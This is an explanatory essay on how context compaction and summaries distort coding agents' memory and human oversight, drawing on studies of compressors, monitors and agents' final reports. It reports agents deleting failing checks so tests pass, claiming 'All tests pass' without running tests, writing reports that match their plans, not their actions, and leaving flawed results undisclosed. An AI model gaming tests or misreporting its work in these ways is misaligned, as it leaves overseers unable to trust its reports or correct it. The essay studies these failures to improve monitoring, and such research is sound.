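A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Each time an agent needs a decision from its model, it sends the instructions, the model's earlier replies and the outputs of its tools, and this history grows with every step. *Compaction* replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter version from which it continues. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how popular coding agents do this:

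1. The history grows until it nears the model's input limit, for instance 95% of it.
2. A compressor, usually a language model with instructions to summarize, writes a shorter version.
3. The agent's software removes the history from the model's input and puts the summary in its place, often along with the original task and the latest step.
4. The model chooses its next action from this shorter input, and the history starts to grow again.
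5. At the next compaction, the compressor works from the previous summary and the new steps.

Running summaries of books have the same weakness, since a reason left out of one version is missing from the next. Unlike a summary of a novel, though, an agent's summary affects what happens next, because the agent's later actions depend on it.

### How a guess can pass for an observation

Suppose that in the constructed log, the model updates the library and then writes, "That has probably fixed the date bug." Compaction happens before the next test run, and the summary reads, "Fixed the date bug by updating the library." Before compaction, the context showed that this was the model's own remark and that no test had confirmed it. Afterwards, the summary states the fix as a fact, just like "The tests failed", which came from the test program.

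*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports a similar problem in a real session. A user wanted cleaner text when copying from Pi, a program for running coding agents. The agent worked out that an add-on could intercept Pi's copying function and decided to write one. Before it did, compaction summarized the session, and the agent then wrongly told the user that such an add-on was impossible.

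The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Pi's compressor doesn't receive the model's private reasoning, where the agent had made its decision. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that the copying function was inaccessible. Some agents mistook this claim for their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", although it had concluded the opposite.

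This was a single case, and the error was closer to a silent inversion than to a wrong cause. The false verdict may not have been what changed the agents' plans, since there was no clear link between how negative a summary was and the outcome. Losing the original decision may have been enough to change them.

### Failed runs that followed the summary

Min and Chen (2026) studied how often such entries lead to failure in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tracing failed runs back to the action responsible. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for messages, payments and similar errands. The compressor came from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. The agent failed in 44 runs, and they excluded nine of these because the official solution was faulty.

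In 29 of the remaining 35 runs, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only four of these entries, contradicted three, and provided no support for the other 22.

Min and Chen don't report how many of the 29 entries concerned causes or sequence, and none of their categories covers either. In 15 runs, the entry restated the task with a different meaning. For example, a user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request", the summary changed this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had. Another five entries contained an instruction to report a result that nobody wanted, and three contained a wrong fact, such as a wrong payment total. The last six carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete. This last error is the closest to an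 error of sequence, because it puts the end of the task too early. None of the published examples involves a false cause.

The study therefore shows that agents act on unsupported statements, but it doesn't show that false causes often make them fail. The figure of 29 out of 35 also counts similar failures separately. Nine of the failures came from variants of one task, and counting each combination of task type and failure pattern once gives 15 out of 19. The researchers don't report how often agents carried out unsupported entries in successful runs. This could be common, because most unsupported entries are harmless. In a separate sample, 90.6% of them were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported entries.

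Unsupported entries are common partly because developers ask the compressor for information that no tool output can supply. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems, and 21 of them included requests for decisions or next steps. Up to 67.7% of the to-do entries in OpenClaw's summaries had no source, compared with 3.4% of the entries for exact names and numbers.

### Removing entries without a source

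Min and Chen propose a remedy called source-judged compaction:

1. The compressor writes its summary as usual.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for relevant passages.
3. A judging model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool output or from the previous summary.
4. The program deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

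The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Summary after source checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

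The gains range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, for less than $0.002 per task. The average success rate improved less, by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings, and fell by 1.0 point in the fourth.

This method would probably miss many false causes, as checkers that score only events do. The judge decides whether an entry contains information from a source, so a false "because" between two recorded events could pass. Min and Chen acknowledge that their method keeps an entry that draws a wrong conclusion from a real observation. The previous summary also counts as a source, so a false cause kept in one summary has a source at the next compaction.

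A stricter judge could check each causal link separately, without counting the previous summary as evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

### What CompAct-Bench counts

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at what compaction loses. They took 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary, with as many actions as the original run had left.

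On average, the agent now finished 56.7% of the tasks. The best compressor, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol list what the agent needed to know at each stopping point, before it saw any summary. The lists averaged 27.9 items:

- facts (38.4%), including relations between things
- progress, such as finished and pending work (24.4%)
- constraints and goals (20.7%)
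- epistemic status, meaning whether something was confirmed, rejected or still a guess (16.5%)

The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. GPT-5.6-Sol also gave the errors six labels, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The table gives the percentage of failed runs with each error. An "early failure" is a run that ended before the agent used up its actions, for example with a wrong answer. The last column is an interpretation of the labels' definitions, since no label is specific to causal or temporal errors.

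| Label | Early failures | Ran out of actions | Causal or temporal errors it could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission: an important fact is missing | 47.8 | 48.8 | A missing causal link, if it was on the list |
| Factual distortion: a statement contradicts the history | 40.3 | 35.2 | Swapped cause and effect, or events in the wrong order |
| Premature commitment: a guess becomes a conclusion | 56.7 | 46.0 | A suspected cause stated as the known one |
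| Lost resolution: a settled question disappears or reopens | 0.0 | 3.6 | A cause that the agent had already ruled out |
| Progress or state loss: finished or pending work is wrong | 55.2 | 44.6 | A step reported as done before it happened |
| Constraint or goal distortion: a requirement changes | 25.4 | 24.3 | None directly |

A wrong date and a swapped cause would both count as factual distortions, so these figures don't measure the rate of causal errors. They also cover only failed runs, and without the rates for successful runs, it isn't clear how much any error raised the risk of failure.

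Premature commitment is the most relevant label because it covers guesses that are mistaken for observations. In one task, the agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before compaction, it found Emmanuel College, which matched the description except that "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. One compressor put the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong answer two actions later. Other summaries mentioned the doubt about the name, and agents that continued from them searched for longer, though most still answered incorrectly.

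### What the agent does differently afterwards

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how an agent continued from each of 590 points in AppWorld tasks with and without its context compacted into a summary. MiniMax-M3 was both agent and compressor. With the summary, the agent's next action produced an error about 11 more times per 100 than without it. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier steps.

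The agent was also less likely to end a completed task when it worked from a summary. The researchers reconstructed the moment before the end of each task and sampled the model's next action. Under the tightest length limit, the model chose to finish 44.6% of the time with a summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% when the software had dropped the oldest steps and kept the newest ones word for word.

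Min and colleagues suggest that a summary can flatten an ordered sequence of actions and results into a general account of progress and plans, so the agent loses its place. Another of their experiments supports this. They measured how far the model's choices departed from those it made with the full history, where 0 means no difference. The distance was 0.149 when the newest steps stayed word for word, 0.233 when the compressor summarized them, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the summary preserved less than half of the newest steps' influence:

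(0.289 − 0.233) ÷ (0.289 − 0.149) = 40%

The results fit a loss of temporal links but don't prove it. The researchers note that they can't fully separate the effects of missing information, distorted accounts of progress, and failure to use what the summary kept. They also didn't check whether the summaries put events in the wrong order.

### Two histories with the same summary

A better compressor would make fewer errors, but Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KVMEM* that no compressor can be safe for every later question. A summary is shorter than its source, so two different histories can have the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, an agent can't answer it from the summary.

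This can happen even if the histories differ only in what caused what. Here are two constructed ones:

In *History A*, the tests fail on a date check. The agent updates the date library and deletes a check. The tests pass because the update corrected the dates.

*History B:* The tests fail on a date check. The agent updates the date library and deletes that check. The tests then pass because the check is gone.

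A compressor could write the same summary for both:

"The tests failed on a date check. The agent updated the date library and deleted a check. The tests now pass."

Now suppose the new library conflicts with another package, and the user asks whether the update is what made the tests pass. The right answer is yes for history A and no for history B. But the model receives identical text in both cases, so it has the same probability *p* of answering yes. If the two histories are equally likely, then:

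chance of a correct answer = ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

No increase in the model's intelligence can improve on this coin toss as long as the model has only the summary.

A few more words, such as "because of the update", would tell these two histories apart, so the argument doesn't show that summaries must lose causes. But a summary of a long history has no room for every link, and the compressor has to select which ones to keep before anyone asks the question. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions is as long as the shortest message in a well-studied problem where a sender must help someone answer a question the sender hasn't seen.

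An agent may also have information besides the summary. In history B, it could restore the deleted check, run the tests and see them fail. When Chen and colleagues removed both the history and the summary from half-finished programming tasks, the agent still completed 58% to 72% of them from the program files alone. In web search, where the agent had no such files, it completed 7% to 27%. But files usually show what an agent did better than why it worked, and an agent that believes the update fixed the dates has little reason to restore the check and rerun the tests.

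### Going back to the full record

The usual reply to the argument is that no information has to be lost. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that agents often store the full transcript and only stop showing it to the model. Writing a fresh summary for every question would be too slow and expensive. They estimate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5. An agent could instead search the transcript for the one passage it needs, which would settle the question at once in history B.

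Woolford and Suzuki tested their own compaction method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible remarks word for word but removes tool outputs and private reasoning. The agent is told what is missing and can search the full record, including its reasoning. With this method, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 for the default summary.

However, the agents mostly searched for exact tool outputs, which made up 29 of their 37 requests. Only eight requests were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the original plan. Five agents adopted it at once and succeeded, while the sixth asked too late, after settling on another approach. When the researchers removed the explanation of what was missing, the agents again made 37 requests, and none was about a decision.

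Retrieval can also return events without the link between them. With another compaction tool, pi-vcc, agents could search their earlier actions but not their reasoning. One agent retrieved its past searches and the files it had read, but not what it had concluded from them. It then wrote, "Now I have the complete context", and built something else. An agent that retrieved only the library update and the passing tests could likewise get the cause wrong.

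Software can fetch old material without waiting for the agent to ask. Chai and colleagues store the history in the form the model has already processed, and their system retrieves the parts that seem relevant at each step. On a set of long programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. They didn't measure whether the system recovered causes.

Retrieval is likely to help more when a summary omits a cause than when it invents one. A careful agent might look up a missing cause, but a wrong one gives it no reason to search, just as the reversed clinical note gave the doctor no reason to ask. The compressor could attach the numbers of the supporting log steps to each causal claim, much like the excerpts proposed for clinical notes. The agent could then read those steps before doing anything that depends on the claim, such as releasing the program.

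## Overseers who read summaries instead of the record

An agent with a faulty summary of its own work can sometimes recover by searching the full log. The people responsible for the agent could also read that log, but they often don't have time to read every log, so they read summaries written by language models. If a summary gives the wrong cause for an event, an overseer (a person or model responsible for judging what an AI system did) can approve bad work or blame the wrong party.

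### Why overseers use summaries

In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Judging such a summary would normally mean reading the novel, but OpenAI's reviewers instead read the model's own summaries of the novel's parts. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) says the company tried this because, as models do harder work, people find the results harder to judge and may miss problems.

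*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of hierarchical merging. At each level, reviewers compared a summary only with the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. Each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much without this shortcut.

With this shortcut, a reviewer at one level can't see an error made at the level below. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that the character had asked for "her hand in marriage". A reviewer who checked the next summary up against this one would have no reason to question the marriage proposal.

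Summaries can also lose motives, such as Ines's reason for breaking the pump. Wu and colleagues point out that a novel may show growing love or resentment through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. To test the finished summaries, OpenAI paid two people to read each of 40 books in full. Their ratings were lower than those at any single level because errors from every level had accumulated.

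Anthropic later used a similar method to look for misuse of its models. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how the company reviews "computer use", a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer:

1. A model summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.
2. A model combines many of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
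3. The report also rates how harmful the pattern looks, and staff use the rating to decide what to review.

The reports can reveal things that no single interaction would. For example, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern across many requests shows which.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor faults, and neither measures how many had the wrong cause or order.

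The reports on overall patterns were harder to check because they contained broader inferences. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This protects users from false accusations, but it is less likely to catch a report that makes harmful use look innocent, because the reviewer would probably not open the interactions.

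### Judgments that depend on direction

An overseer who reads only a summary could be wrong about what happened in the coding agent's constructed log. The agent updated a date library, which didn't fix the failing check, and then deleted the check, which made the tests pass.

Responsibility for a failure depends on what caused it. Suppose the program later gives a customer the wrong date. An overseer who has read "The tests passed because the agent updated the library" would probably suspect a fault in the new library and complain to its developers. The log shows that the agent had hidden an existing bug.

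Motive is harder to judge, even from the log. The log doesn't support a plausible summary such as "The agent deleted the check to make the tests pass", because it records only the effect of the deletion, not its purpose. The agent might have wrongly concluded that the check was obsolete, so a strict rule of faithfulness would count "to" as an unsupported claim about motive. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent was cheating or mistaken should look for any reason it gave at the time.

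Whether the agent disobeyed can depend on whether a warning came before or after its action. Suppose the log also contains this message from the user: "Don't remove any checks without asking me." If the message came before the deletion, the agent ignored an instruction. If it came afterwards, the agent showed poor judgment but broke no explicit rule. The summary "The agent deleted a check, although the user had told it not to" is true only in the first case. A summary that kept the step numbers would let the overseer tell the two cases apart.

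### What agents report about their own work

For many developers, the summary of the log is the message that the coding agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims. On average, a message referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions.

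A short report has to leave out most actions, so this figure alone isn't worrying. The results on order are more relevant. For sessions in which the agent had stated a plan, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated:

repair = share of the report's sequence that fits the plan − share that fits the log

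A positive score means the report resembles what the agent planned more than what it did. The median was zero, and 38.7% of the 2,327 reports had positive scores. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports were usually closer to the log than to the plan.

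Suppose the agent in the constructed log had planned to update the library and rerun the tests. A report that followed the plan would read, "I updated the library, and the tests now pass." This report would leave out the deletion and imply that the update worked.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that agents intend to mislead. Their measure is coarse. It counts both an edit that repairs a function and an edit that deletes a check as writing, and a report with four claims can receive only a few possible scores.

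Some reports claimed results that no recorded action could have produced. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it read files and searched for text but never ran a test. A person checked 99 claims against the logs and found support for only 36. Simple matching rules had failed to place these 99 claims, so the share of unsupported claims in ordinary reports is probably lower.

### Missed errors and lost links

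Automatic checkers are an imperfect safeguard because they often miss errors in the order of events. GPT-5.2-chat had a recall of 36.25% for such errors in the *LongNovel* benchmark.

As an illustration, suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an order error and a checker has the same recall:

errors caught = 50 × 0.3625 ≈ 18

errors missed = 50 − 18 = 32

If the checker also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound summaries, reviewers would have to sort 95 false alarms from the 18 real errors. Of the 887 summaries that passed, 32 (3.6%) would still be wrong, compared with 5% before the check. A checker might do better or worse on agents' logs than on novels.

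Another illustration concerns summaries of summaries. An agent's history might go through compaction, then the agent's final report, then a reviewer's summary of the session, then a report on many sessions. If each of these four layers keeps a causal link with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then:

share of links that survive = 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

About 19 in 100 links would be lost overall, but a reviewer who compared each layer only with the one below it, as OpenAI's reviewers did, would find every layer 95% complete.

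The layers of summary probably aren't independent. A link prominent enough to survive one summary may also survive the next, so the total loss could be smaller than if they were. But a layer can also weaken a link by changing "because" to "after", which makes the link easier for the next layer to drop.

### More coverage, less detail

The usual defence of summaries is that without them, overseers would realistically leave most records unread. This is a strong argument, because even an unreliable summary can be much better than nothing for deciding which logs to open. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 logs contain a serious violation and an overseer has time to read 20 logs. A random 20 would include a violation only about one time in five. If the overseer instead read summaries of all 1,000, and those summaries revealed only half of the violations, the overseer would still find five.

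The argument assumes that summaries reveal a reasonable share of the violations that matter. Readers may easily spot a forbidden purchase in a summary because it is a single event, but they may overlook the deleted check, which looks like routine cleanup unless the summary explains how deleting it affected the tests. If most serious violations were like the deleted check, reading more summaries would help much less.

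It also supports using summaries to choose which logs to read, but not to decide cases. An overseer should read the relevant steps in the log before blaming or clearing anyone. The overseer should also read a random sample of logs whose summaries looked harmless, because reading only flagged logs gives no idea of how many violations the summaries left out.

### AgentMonBench and links to the source

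Even an overseer with the full record may not find the important decision in it. *AgentMonBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests how well models do this when they monitor coding agents. It comes from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, and has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers delete requirements from a program's documentation. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the documentation no longer specifies.
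- In *SilentSwap*, they change five behaviors in a program so that it no longer matches its documentation but still passes its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- In *FeedbackTrace*, they take a real coding session and cut it off just before the user objects to something. The monitor has to name the decision that needed the user's attention. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

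Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organize the record, which they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a coding session, it works like this:

1. A program splits the session into pieces of evidence. Each piece is a paragraph of the agent's writing or a tool call with its result, and keeps its original wording and location.
2. The program groups the pieces into behaviors, each made up of a request, the agent's actions and its response.
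3. It groups the behaviors by task and records explicit relations between the groups.
4. The monitor reads the behaviors for each task in their original order and cites the evidence for what it finds.

No language model is used until the last step, so rewording can't introduce a false "because" into the graph. The monitor can still misinterpret the evidence. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for three of the eight models, first with the original record or program and then with the graph.

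| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentSwap: locate the changed code | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.555 → 0.681 |
| SilentSwap: explain the change | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.690 → 0.730 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite relevant evidence | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.480 → 0.600 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| FeedbackTrace: name the decision | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.420 → 0.505 |

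The graph helped all three models find evidence, but it did not help GPT-5.6 Sol explain what had changed in the code. An overseer could therefore receive the relevant excerpts along with an incorrect explanation of what they mean.

These results don't measure the harm done by summaries, because the comparison was with the original record. Measuring that harm would require giving the same monitors an ordinary summary of each session as well. The results do show that having the full record doesn't guarantee good oversight. Without the graph, three of the models cited relevant evidence in an average of 66.7% of the shortest sessions but only 42.2% of the longest. The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

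Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as part of a review procedure, and tried it on five research tasks. Two of the problems it revealed were about causes. In one task, checks on a connection to an online service passed only because the program had reused a stored response, so they didn't show that the connection worked. In another, a new method beat an old one, but the two had received unequal search budgets, so the gain couldn't be credited to the method alone. Codex hadn't disclosed either problem without the review procedure. Because the cases were selected, they show that the procedure can work but not how often it does.

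### Summaries of a model's reasoning

An overseer who wants to know why a model did something may read its reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. With the leading commercial models, this usually means reading another summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the original reasoning and show users what appears to be a summarized version.

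Sometimes there is no summary to read. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. OpenAI's summary of the reasoning was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, depending on the prompt, although the model had used thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning. The researchers did not grade the summaries because even a complete one might misrepresent the model's reasoning.

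Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that summaries are less detailed than the reasoning behind them. A summary could lose the direction of the reasoning. If a model already had an answer and only checked it, the summary could present the check as how the model reached the answer.

Such an error would matter most when the answer is a judgment about someone. Suppose a model screening a job application immediately decides to reject it, then looks for weaknesses to justify the rejection. A summary might read, "The applicant has a gap in employment and few references, so the model recommends rejection." Both weaknesses may be real, but the summary presents them as the reasons for a decision that came first, so an overseer checking for discrimination would look at the wrong reasons.

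A model's final answer may also omit what influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged hints that accompanied a question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers, so someone who read only the answers would not have learned that there was a hint. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 95.5% of its reasoning texts and 72.5% of its answers. The test looked for keywords, so it measures whether a model mentioned the hint, not how much the hint affected the answer.

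Showing overseers the full reasoning would remove errors introduced by the summary, but the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether people can see a model's reasoning, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, and whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behavior. In its study of security flaws in code, a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In another study, a monitor could tell when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change.

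### Explanations and false trust

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems each, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The five groups of 25 people differed only in the explanation given with the answers. The table gives the results in percent.

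| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

False trust is the share of misplaced acceptances:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

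Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and their summaries can make wrong answers harder to detect, but their figures don't support this for summaries. People who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and their false trust was lower. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of three points could easily be chance. The figures are more consistent with summaries making little difference, which is still a poor result for something meant to help people judge an answer.

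Participants judged 77.3% of answers correct when they found the summary helpful and 25.0% when they didn't, although only half of the answers in the study were correct. This result is more concerning because helpful-sounding summaries may have persuaded people. But the reverse is also possible, since people who already believe an answer are likely to find the explanation for it helpful.

The arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. Something similar might help with causal claims in summaries of agents' work. A summary of the constructed log could include the claim that the update may have fixed the tests, along with the facts that the same check failed after the update and that the agent later deleted that check. But the experiment used exam problems and summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not apply to agents' work or to the summaries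 that AI companies display.

### Whether causal errors change decisions

The closest evidence on agents' work comes from three studies with 12 participants each. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser.

In the first study, participants could watch and correct the agent, but ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets still ended in a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The cart contained only two, but the participant believed the log.

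The researchers then tried different ways of summarizing the agent's steps. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a layout that listed the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". A false cause in a summary could easily make a process seem that way. For example, "The agent updated the library, so the tests passed" sounds reasonable even if the update isn't why they passed.

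A final design based on these results helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants.

No published study seems to have measured how often a causal error in a summary changes an overseer's decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the whole presentation, and Palod and colleagues varied the kind of explanation, but neither study compared versions that differed in only one causal link. People often read causes into research summaries that state only associations. This makes an effect on overseers plausible, but those readers were not making decisions about an agent.

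The constructed log would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give some overseers a faithful summary and others a version with an inversion, an invention or an omission, then ask each whether to release the program. If 20% chose to release it after the faithful summary and 70% after the one that credited the update, the false cause would have changed the decision for about half of them. Another group should receive a summary with an ordinary error, such as the wrong library version, to show whether causal errors do more damage. Some overseers should also be free to open the log, because a false cause does less harm if it makes people suspicious enough to check.
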